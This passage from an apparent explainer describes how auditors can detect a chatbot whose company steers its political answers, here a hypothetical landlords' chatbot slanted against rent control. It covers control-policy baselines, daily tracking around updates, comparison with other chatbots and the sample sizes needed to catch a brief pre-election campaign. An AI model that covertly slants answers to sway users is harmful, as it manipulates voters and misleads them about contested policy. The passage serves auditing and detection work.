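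Another approach uses many controls to estimate how large an innocent bias usually is. Bots and colleagues describe two early medical applications, which used 37 and 67 controls. An auditor could measure the chatbot's slant on 40 policies that nobody has an obvious motive to manipulate. Suppose the average slant is 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the slant against rent control is 0.9, about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. If innocent slants follow a bell curve, fewer than one policy in a hundred would be that far from the average. This would justify a closer look at rent control, but some innocent topics will also have unusually large slants.

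### Tracking answers before and after an update

Two measurements can show that a chatbot has changed but not when. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 twice, two months apart, and could not tell from those results whether its behaviour had shifted gradually or suddenly. An auditor who asks the same questions every day can see whether a change coincides with an update. If the change is sudden, a slow drift in public debate is unlikely to have caused it.

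News can also change answers overnight, especially if the chatbot searches the web. The auditor can allow for this by tracking other companies' chatbots over the same period. Suppose the landlords' chatbot goes from 0.2 to 0.9 points against rent control, while the others go from 0.2 to 0.4 after a study criticizing rent control appears. Subtracting the others' change leaves 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 points that the news does not explain, assuming it affected all the chatbots equally.

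The remaining explanations include any other change in the update, such as new training data, a different search tool or a revised safety policy. If the company publishes its system prompts, the auditor can check whether the instructions changed on the same day.

Detecting a short campaign requires frequent measurements. An auditor needs about 64 answers before the change and 64 after it to detect a jump of half a standard deviation. If the steering lasts only for the week before a vote, the auditor must collect at least nine answers a day, all from accounts in the targeted district. A slant that appears a week before the vote and vanishes the day after is hard to attribute to training data, though it could also come from temporary rules that a company introduces for political answers during an election.
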